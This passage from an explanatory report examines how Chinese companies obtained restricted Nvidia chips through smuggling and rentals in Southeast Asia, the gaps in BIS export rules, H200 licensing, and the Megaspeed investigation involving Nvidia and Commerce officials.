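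CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied about 10% of the capacity China added in 2024 for training models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the capacity it added for running them (range 1% to 30%). The second share is lower because Chinese companies could still legally buy the H20, which was good at running models.

The smuggled share can be large either because the controls are weak or because they work well enough to leave buyers few legal sources. The Financial Times found that sellers moved more than $1 billion worth of banned chips in about three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Those sales are evidence that chips got past the controls, but the new restriction had also raised demand for smuggled chips. None of the three methods estimates how much compute China would have had without the controls.

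Smuggled compute will shrink as a share of the world total unless smuggling grows quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Smuggled compute grew faster than that in 2025, tripling largely because smugglers switched to better chips. The new license requirements for Southeast Asia may make another such increase harder. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, The Rakyat Post said.

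## How do Chinese companies use restricted chips in other countries?

Chinese companies use restricted chips abroad by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or by renting time on chips that someone else owns. They may get at least as much compute this way as from chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100 equivalents.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. But as most lawyers understood the rules, renting the chips to the same company needed no license until November 2026.

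Renting restricted chips abroad grew into a large business. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the best chips as the controls shut Chinese buyers out of that market, according to lawyers writing in National Law Review (2026). The lawyers suspect that some of those chips went on to China, but a company that could legally sell the computing power had less reason to smuggle the hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

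### From the chip purchase to the training run

One of the best-documented rentals involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore in late 2023. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that they planned to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Reuters, summarizing the report, said Aolani had about $100 million of hardware at the time.

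A cloud company can't easily grow 25-fold on its own money, so it normally signs a large customer first and borrows against the rent that customer will pay. ByteDance had already been leasing H100 servers from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Someone had reportedly made initial payments for the new systems, but it was not clear who was funding them.

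Aolani could then order the servers because exports to Malaysia still did not require a license and Aolani, which has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, did not count as Chinese. Nvidia had no objection to the deal. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* pointed out that ByteDance could not have bought the same chips for use in China, because even the Trump administration's looser policy excludes them.

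The chips then need a building with enough electricity. Dividing 36,000 chips among 500 systems gives 72 per system, the same number as in the rack found in Shanghai. A rack of that size draws around 120 kilowatts, so 500 would need about 60 megawatts. Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

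After that, the customer's engineers can stay in Beijing. In a typical rental, they connect over the network, upload their training text and code, and start the job. The data center's staff keep the machines running and don't need to know what model the customer is training. The program regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, and the engineers download the final version. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second could send it to China in a little over two hours, and it could then run on any suitable chips there.

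ByteDance did not say publicly which models it would train in Malaysia. The Journal's sources said it wanted the chips for AI research outside China and to serve customers around the world. The planned Aolani cluster would be equivalent to 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, with about 40 times the arithmetic speed of the cluster that DeepSeek reported using for V3. Many Chinese labs trained their flagship models in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, relying on Nvidia chips especially for the intensive early stages, according to a later Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

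It is unclear how much of the cluster exists. In September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia to install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 chips from earlier plans, fewer than the 36,000 in the March report, so either the ByteDance project had shrunk or Aolani was counting only part of it. The agreement includes revenue sharing and credit support, which would give Nvidia a financial interest in Aolani's rentals as well as in the chip sale. In October, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia. A month later, after the new rule on remote access came out, bankers began to reconsider financing Aolani's chip purchases for ByteDance, while Aolani said it was working to stay compliant.

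### The 2023 license rule and the 2009 advice

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies, giving the example of a Chinese cloud company that receives chips for its data center abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). The rule did not expressly cover cases like Aolani's, in which a Singaporean company receives the chips and a Chinese company uses them.

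BIS had already said that renting out compute was not itself an export. In October 2008 a company asked how the regulations applied to cloud computing, then a new business. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to them, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers did not even have to ask a customer's nationality (Hamamoto 2026, *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*). The main exception was for providers who knew they were helping with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons.

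BIS (2014) addressed the same question for software that customers use in the cloud without downloading, and kept its earlier position. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third such opinion. None of the three opinions covered AI chips, which did not have their own entry on the control list until 2022.

In 2023, a commenter warned BIS that rented computing could undermine the supercomputer controls and asked what it intended, given its earlier opinions. BIS replied that it shared the concern and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". It didn't withdraw the opinions or mention that the license rule it was publishing in the same document might already cover some rentals.

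### The customer-identity proposal of 2024

A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who rented compute to train large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on emergency powers against malicious hacking, so it did not have to argue that renting out a computer was an export.

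The department never finished the rule. Industry groups objected to the cost and the effect on customers' privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training. The identity checks rested on an earlier order that remained in force, so the department could probably still have required them.

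The proposal would have done little about Aolani, which is not an American cloud company and, as far as anyone has reported, does not resell for one. But it could have shown the US government how much compute American clouds rent to Chinese customers, an amount analysts still have to guess.

### The gap after May 2025

The confusion about subsidiaries arose because BIS moved the license requirement for the fastest chips into a rule it later stopped enforcing. In January 2025, it moved the requirement for these chips, listed in entry 3A090.a, from the 2023 provision to the worldwide license section of the AI Diffusion Rule. It left the requirement for the slower chips in 3A090.b where it was. In May 2025, it told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

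Read literally, this meant that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore still needed a license for a mid-range chip but not for a B200. Some companies seem to have acted on this reading or a similar one. Subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere bought advanced chips from American suppliers or regional distributors, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

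On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, claiming that no restrictions remained on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS said in its guidance that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies had never lapsed. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring accepted this reading on CM Trade Law (2026).

Trump administration officials then argued that week about whether they had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times, retelling Bloomberg's report of the dispute, says the gap may have lasted 18 months. But little more than 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance, and the requirement had moved only in January 2025.

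BIS probably has the better legal argument. Nobody in the government had announced an end to the 2023 requirement, and it would have been absurd to keep it only for the weaker chips. But BIS created the ambiguity and took a year to correct it, which gave sellers a plausible excuse for supplying subsidiaries. There is no public count of the chips that subsidiaries received that year.

The move also made the law stricter. The 2023 provision applied only if the seller knew that the chips were going to a Chinese-owned company. Hogan Lovells notes that under the requirement's new section, a seller can break the law without knowing it. But BIS told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using chips already in place until further notice, if their activities were otherwise lawful. The guidance did not settle whether rentals were legal.

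### Were some rentals already illegal?

In November 2026, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that requires a license for data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. BIS called this "a logical extension of existing controls", but it also claimed that the 2023 license requirement already covered some rentals. In its view, that requirement applied if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the data center's compute. According to WilmerHale, BIS urged companies that had violated the 2023 requirement to report themselves.

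If BIS is right, anyone who knowingly shipped servers to Malaysia for a data center that mainly served ByteDance would have needed a license, even though exports to Malaysia did not otherwise require one.

BIS's argument is better than it first looks. Its 2009 opinion covered the rental of computing capacity, but shipping a server to Malaysia is clearly an export. If the exporter knows that ByteDance will use nearly all of the server's time, it is reasonable to say that the server is for ByteDance. On this reading, the opinion and the 2023 requirement are compatible, because the opinion applies to the rental and the requirement applies to the earlier shipment.

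But BIS seems not to have told the industry this for three years. The National Law Review article accuses it of applying a ban on rentals retroactively. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Hamamoto noted that in April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a strong supporter of the controls, wrote that restrictions on using such chips through the cloud were "non-existent".

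Other law firms described the November rule as new. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as closing a gap. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) states that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule as breaking "new regulatory ground". These descriptions aren't neutral, because law firms have clients with rentals to defend, but the Select Committee had no such interest.

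BIS also gave data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days to get a license. This is consistent with its view that some rentals were already illegal, because the two tests cover different cases. Even by BIS's account, a large data center could legally rent 40% of its compute to Chinese companies without a license until November 2026, but it now needs one. It is less clear how BIS would treat a center that rented them 60%, which might count as either an existing business with 90 days to apply or a violator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that BIS has left important questions open about which arrangements qualify.

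A company accused over a shipment from 2024 or 2025 could cite the 2009 opinion and the October 2023 reply, and a court might well decide that the company had no fair warning. The claim may be more useful to BIS as a threat to get companies to disclose their deals than as a basis for prosecutions.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower figure adds up the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed, while the upper figure is an estimate of all the rentable AI compute in the world.

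| King's steps to the upper figure | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 | 20 |
| Left after removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 |
| Left after removing chips that American frontier labs use | 11 |
| Left after sorting out the smaller buyers | 9 |

Chinese companies could reach 9 million only if no other customer rented any chips. King thinks the number is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate. A simulation by ChinaTalk gives about 1 million.

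Cloud companies know who pays them but rarely disclose it, and King is not aware of any that report the figure to the US government. Even a provider's own records may not show a Chinese customer who rents through an intermediary. Press reports miss deals that nobody leaked, and the deals they do cover may not yet be working clusters, as was the case with Aolani's when the Journal first wrote about it.

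One could also estimate rentals indirectly, as ChinaTalk suggests, by subtracting the compute in China from the total that Chinese AI companies must be using. ChinaTalk estimates total use at about 2.8 million H100e. If 1.8 million of that is in China, the companies rent the other million. But the result is very sensitive to errors. If total use were 20% lower, rentals would fall to 440,000, and if it were 20% higher, they would rise to 1.56 million. The analyst who estimated total use admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

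Even the lower figure is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and King calculates that it would raise China's compute by more than 60%. With ChinaTalk's larger count of chips inside China, the increase would be closer to 40%. Chinese companies can also rent better chips than they are allowed to buy. Licenses for the H200 reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 chips, but before November 2026 no such cap applied to rentals, even of newer chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia alone would have given it more computing power than a full allowance of H200s.

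### For and against allowing rentals

Supporters of rental can argue that the United States keeps more control over a rented chip than a sold one, since the owner can close a customer's account if relations with China worsen. The November rule gives this view some support. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told the Journal that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access", and it does not require anyone to find or seize a chip.

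Cloud access can be cut off, but that helps only if someone does it in time. Before November 2026 the US government had no clear power to order Aolani to drop ByteDance, and Aolani would have had little reason to do so on its own, since it needed the rental income to repay its loans. Contracts that run for five to seven years make the problem worse, because the provider then has as much to lose from a cutoff as the customer. A Chinese lab that loses access after finishing a training run still keeps the model.

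The revenue argument depends on who collects the rent. Nvidia earns money when it sells the chips, whoever uses them later. The rent went to a Japanese company in Tencent's case and to a Singaporean one in ByteDance's, although Nvidia has arranged to share some of Aolani's future revenue. American cloud companies that rent to Chinese customers keep more of the money in the United States. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, a ban on renting to Chinese companies would cost it little, because other customers would take the capacity. The ban would cost Nvidia more if demand weakened, and it would hurt Malaysia and other countries that have built data centers partly for this market.

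Jensen Huang's argument that China should stay reliant on American technology supports renting chips to Chinese companies even more than selling them, because renters keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and their rent doesn't go to Huawei. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Journal that Beijing had already decided to "steal the technology or build the technology, or both". If that is right, rental gives Chinese labs more compute while the government builds its own chip industry anyway. A ban on rental would push some of the demand toward smugglers. Industry insiders told the Journal that Chinese companies were already looking for ways into American and European data centers through local firms without obvious ties to China, though they expected this to be risky and clusters large enough for training to be hard to find.

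How much this access matters depends on whether the United States is more worried about China's military or its commercial AI companies. A foreign data center is a poor place for military secrets, since its owner controls the machines and might be cooperating with American intelligence. If the main aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, renting them to ByteDance is less worrying than selling them to it. Some risk remains, since the Carnegie Endowment counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. But if the aim is to keep Chinese commercial AI behind, a lab that trains its model in Malaysia gets nearly the same benefit as one that owns the chips.

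On either view, the government's policy is hard to explain. BIS now reviews both H200 sales to China and large rentals abroad case by case, although the United States could later cut off a renter but not a buyer. BIS recognized the risk of remote access in its January 2026 H200 rules, which required Chinese buyers to screen their customers so that unauthorized parties could not use the chips over a network, according to the Federal Register. It made the same demand of data centers in Malaysia ten months later.

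## Did lobbying and weak enforcement undermine the rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the chip rules, grants the licenses and investigates violations, so staff shortages or pressure from above can weaken the controls at every stage. There has been good evidence of both since early 2025. Nvidia's share of the pressure is harder to determine, because President Trump had his own reasons for letting China buy chips.

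### A small agency and a very large trade

In April 2025 a person familiar with BIS told NPR that restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip were delayed partly because the bureau was short-staffed, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Many senior officials had left in February, including Matthew Boreman, whom NPR called the country's most senior export control expert.

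A single customer in this trade can buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Super Micro's alleged front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and Megaspeed of Singapore imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, but its first disclosed on-site check was in June 2025, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

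Commerce denies that it has been lax. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* (2026) quoted a BIS spokesperson as saying enforcement was "at an all-time high". In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that penalties for export violations had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) pointed out that the departments gave no dollar figures for the penalties. One very large settlement could account for most of the increase. The number of people charged is also hard to interpret, since it can rise when smuggling grows.

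A lack of staff doesn't explain everything BIS left undone. BIS can put a company on the Entity List because of a risk of diversion, without proving a crime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) shows that it listed 26 organizations and three addresses, most of them in China, on October 9, 2025. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that BIS had listed nobody since, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). The next known addition was Megaspeed in November 2026. The gap coincides with a US-China trade truce, though the truce may not be the reason for it.

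### The rule on affiliates

BIS did shelve one rule, the Affiliates Rule, because of the truce. The Entity List names particular companies, so a listed company can often keep buying through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. Stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company that is 30% owned by one listed company and 20% by another. According to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), it does not cover a company that a listed firm controls through board seats while owning less than half of it.

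The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Five days before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, the day the truce runs out. Washington suspended the rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its limits on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

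The suspension probably had little effect on advanced AI chips, because sellers already need a license to supply those to any company with a Chinese parent, listed or not. It matters more for other goods, and for front companies whose owners are on the list. But the government clearly traded a security rule for something else, as Representative Gregory Meeks had feared it would do with chips. The need for rare earths is enough to explain the suspension without any lobbying by Nvidia.

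### The H20, restricted and released

Officials had the H20 restrictions ready to issue in early April 2025. Two people with knowledge of the matter told NPR that the White House put the plan on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. One of them said the pause came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centers.

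The H20's reprieve, which looked like a success for lobbying, ended almost at once. NPR reported it on April 9, the same day that, according to Nvidia, the government told the company the chip needed a license. The following Monday Nvidia promised to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States, and the administration praised it. On Tuesday Nvidia disclosed the license requirement, which it expected to cost $5.5 billion in unsold stock, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025).

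The US government reversed itself again in July. A US official revealed the first H20 licenses in August, two days after Huang met Trump, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue in return. By then China had become reluctant to buy. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied, state media called the chip unsafe, and the Chinese government barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

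### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to "approved customers in China", with 25% going to the United States. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries Reuters' account, says the decision also followed months of lobbying by Huang.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its 25% through an import tariff. It charges the tariff when Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for testing. Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026, a day after BIS released the new license rule, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

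An exporter now gets case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if it meets these main conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- The chip has a TPP under 21,000 and reads its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Shipments of that product to China and Macau total no more than half of those to customers in the United States.
- The exports don't delay any American customer's order.
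- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer screens its users to keep out prohibited ones, and the exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places.

BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 partly because it reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second. Nine months later, the agency was ready to consider exports of the H200, which reads memory 20% faster and does arithmetic more than six times as fast.

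The conditions protect American buyers better than they show what Chinese buyers do with the chips. The laboratory measures how fast a chip is, and Nvidia has little reason to lie about that. The Chinese buyer is responsible for screening the users. BIS says it will routinely confirm what exporters certify, but to confirm the screening it would have to check on data centers inside China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, defended the policy in January. He said controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen American technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's drive to make its own chips while denying it Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

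### How Nvidia argued over the terms

In January, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, joined a call with more than a dozen officials working on the terms for H200 exports. He told them he had discussed the subject with Trump and Huang, and that Trump "wants this to go fast". Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Semafor, adds that one proposed condition would have made sellers identify their buyers' cloud customers before shipping, and that Teter called it a deal-killer. The draft terms also required sellers to vet any customer ordering more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands.

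Nvidia did not get everything it wanted, since the January rule still requires a list of remote users. BIS told Semafor that agencies normally discuss license conditions with a company and revise them if the company's objections are reasonable. It also said that four departments (State, Defense, Energy and Commerce) had to approve the final terms.

Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 licenses faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's description of four departments signing off together, unless the others lost the argument over a sale and then agreed only on its conditions.

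### What BIS approved and what arrived

The license records that Representative Brian Mast released in November 2026 cover applications from December 2025 to May 2026. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship. The approvals averaged about 42,000 chips each, so the bureau had few decisions to make and each had a large effect.

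The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, and AMD's MI325X is at least as fast. The approvals therefore came to at least roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | No |
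| Didi | 99,780 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |

The licenses let each customer buy up to 75,000 chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) shows from the records that Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about twice that number, because they could buy chips from Nvidia and, through subsidiaries, from AMD. Former White House official Chris McGuire doubted that Commerce had carried out any "serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

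Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast calls "fake" and says are fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership ties to firms under US sanctions. The empty offices are suspicious but do not prove smuggling, and Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales through either company. The suspended Affiliates Rule might have applied to them, depending on who owns them and how large those stakes are.

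The approved chips were slow to reach buyers. In February 2026 a Commerce official told a House hearing that, as far as he knew, BIS had not yet approved any H200 sales. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Nvidia hadn't delivered to any of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, which he said wanted Chinese companies to keep investing in domestic chips. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing also reportedly feared that someone might tamper with the chips as they passed through the United States.

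The first sizable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. China's main economic planning agency approved every purchase and made the companies keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses by November. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

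These figures don't fit together well. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys only about 96,000 chips, so Nvidia would have had to record the sale of most of the 600,000 in other quarters, or still own them. If the Hong Kong figure is right, the chips have probably already cleared every US check, since US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Beijing could then let them in without US approval, and China's compute would rise by about as much as smugglers had added in two years.

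### Megaspeed and the stalled investigation

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers for data centers in Southeast Asia and reportedly rents computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. That was not illegal in itself, but US investigators suspect that some of the chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies this, and no government had charged it by early December 2026.

Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake in Megaspeed in 2023 and left in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Much of the public information about the case comes from anonymous officials, so the table gives the source for each claim.

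| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Official statement |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company | Official statement |
| Late summer 2025 | Nvidia's lawyer calls Kessler; limits on BIS investigators follow | Anonymous sources |
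| Late 2025 | The Justice Department asks BIS to pause its work | Anonymous sources |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors | Malaysian trade records, analyzed by Bloomberg |
| February 2026 | Singapore finds insufficient evidence of an offense by Alice Huang | Official statement |
| May, August and November 2026 | Trump approves a crackdown; Commerce does not act | Anonymous sources |
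| November 23, 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Official action |

Bloomberg reported that Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played any part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. BIS had not. In the following weeks, BIS investigators had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction that applied to no other company. They were also told not to mention Megaspeed in external communications.

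Teter also wrote to the investigators and said that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. They refused to meet him and forwarded his email to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. According to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, there is no evidence that Kessler ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia or change a finding. Nvidia says that Teter did not know about Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang when he called, and that the company was trying to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

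The Justice Department may have asked for a pause to protect the case. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials there worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia "had tainted the investigation". But BIS could still have listed Megaspeed during a criminal investigation. A listing might alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about US interest in it since the inspection in June 2025.

The delay may have mattered. Nvidia says it cut off all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Megaspeed imported those 17,544 processors, worth about $787 million, five months later. That is more than eight times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, and each one is much faster. Megaspeed's processors may have come through server makers that already had them in stock. McGuire asked whether Nvidia's ban also covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Putting the whole group on the Entity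 List that autumn would have made any such sale illegal without a license, whoever the seller was. Nobody has shown that these processors left Malaysia.

### The fight inside the government

Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?* summarizes an Axios report, based on six senior sources, about why the listing took so long. In May 2026 a classified memo warned Trump and other officials about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others then urged Lutnick and Kessler to act against Megaspeed, but they refused. Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5.

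At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the step "will start a trade war with China", and Trump replied, "Let's get it done." Afterwards Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick but did not immediately comment on the other claims. Commerce then took another 18 days to list Megaspeed and six related companies, acting only after the affair had made headlines for two weeks.

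The New York Times has separately alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken the limits on chip sales to China. It reported that a planned data center in Malaysia, expected to serve a Chinese technology company, belongs to a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. This connection is a reason to look for a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the client influenced him.

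Singapore's investigation offers some support to both sides. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said the police lacked the evidence to determine that Alice Huang had committed any offense over suspected false declarations about servers. They returned her passport, gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. They had not investigated her for espionage. Megaspeed said the investigation had ended without action against it, but the ministry said on November 12 that the police were still investigating the company and six other people.

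The ministry also complained that Super Micro gave "limited cooperation" when Singapore wanted information about its servers. Singapore had asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025 to step in, with little result, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The lack of evidence may therefore partly reflect how little investigators could get from the United States, though that doesn't make Alice Huang guilty. American officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and the attorney general said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Beijing denies that she was a spy.

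### Jensen Huang's return and his testimony

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 and returned as Nvidia's president and chief executive on November 23. On November 17 the board had said it did not intend to bring him back, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Trump called into the board's meeting and later said, "I convinced them." Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have the administration assure the board that he was not a security risk. He also told the House committees that no federal investigators had questioned anyone at Nvidia about his situation, according to Meeks's account in WSVN's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. If that is true, it is unclear what the administration's assurances would have been based on.

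In a closed interview with two House committees on December 1, Huang said under oath that Nvidia had complied with the export laws and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026) cites the committee's summary, which says he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or what checks it had made. KPBS reported from the transcript that he said he had learned only afterwards that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and did not know why. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's official cloud partners and had bought billions of dollars of its hardware, so either he had forgotten or Nvidia's compliance staff had cut off a very large customer without telling him the reason.

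Huang testified that Alice Huang had never lobbied him against export controls or asked him to press Trump on chip sales. The transcript contains no evidence to the contrary, but the committees' work is at an early stage. They interviewed Teter on December 2, and Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee the next day. Nvidia has since told regulators that it found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls while investigating his conduct, and that it is also looking into a former executive's relationship with an executive at Super Micro.

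### Nvidia's influence or Trump's own policy?

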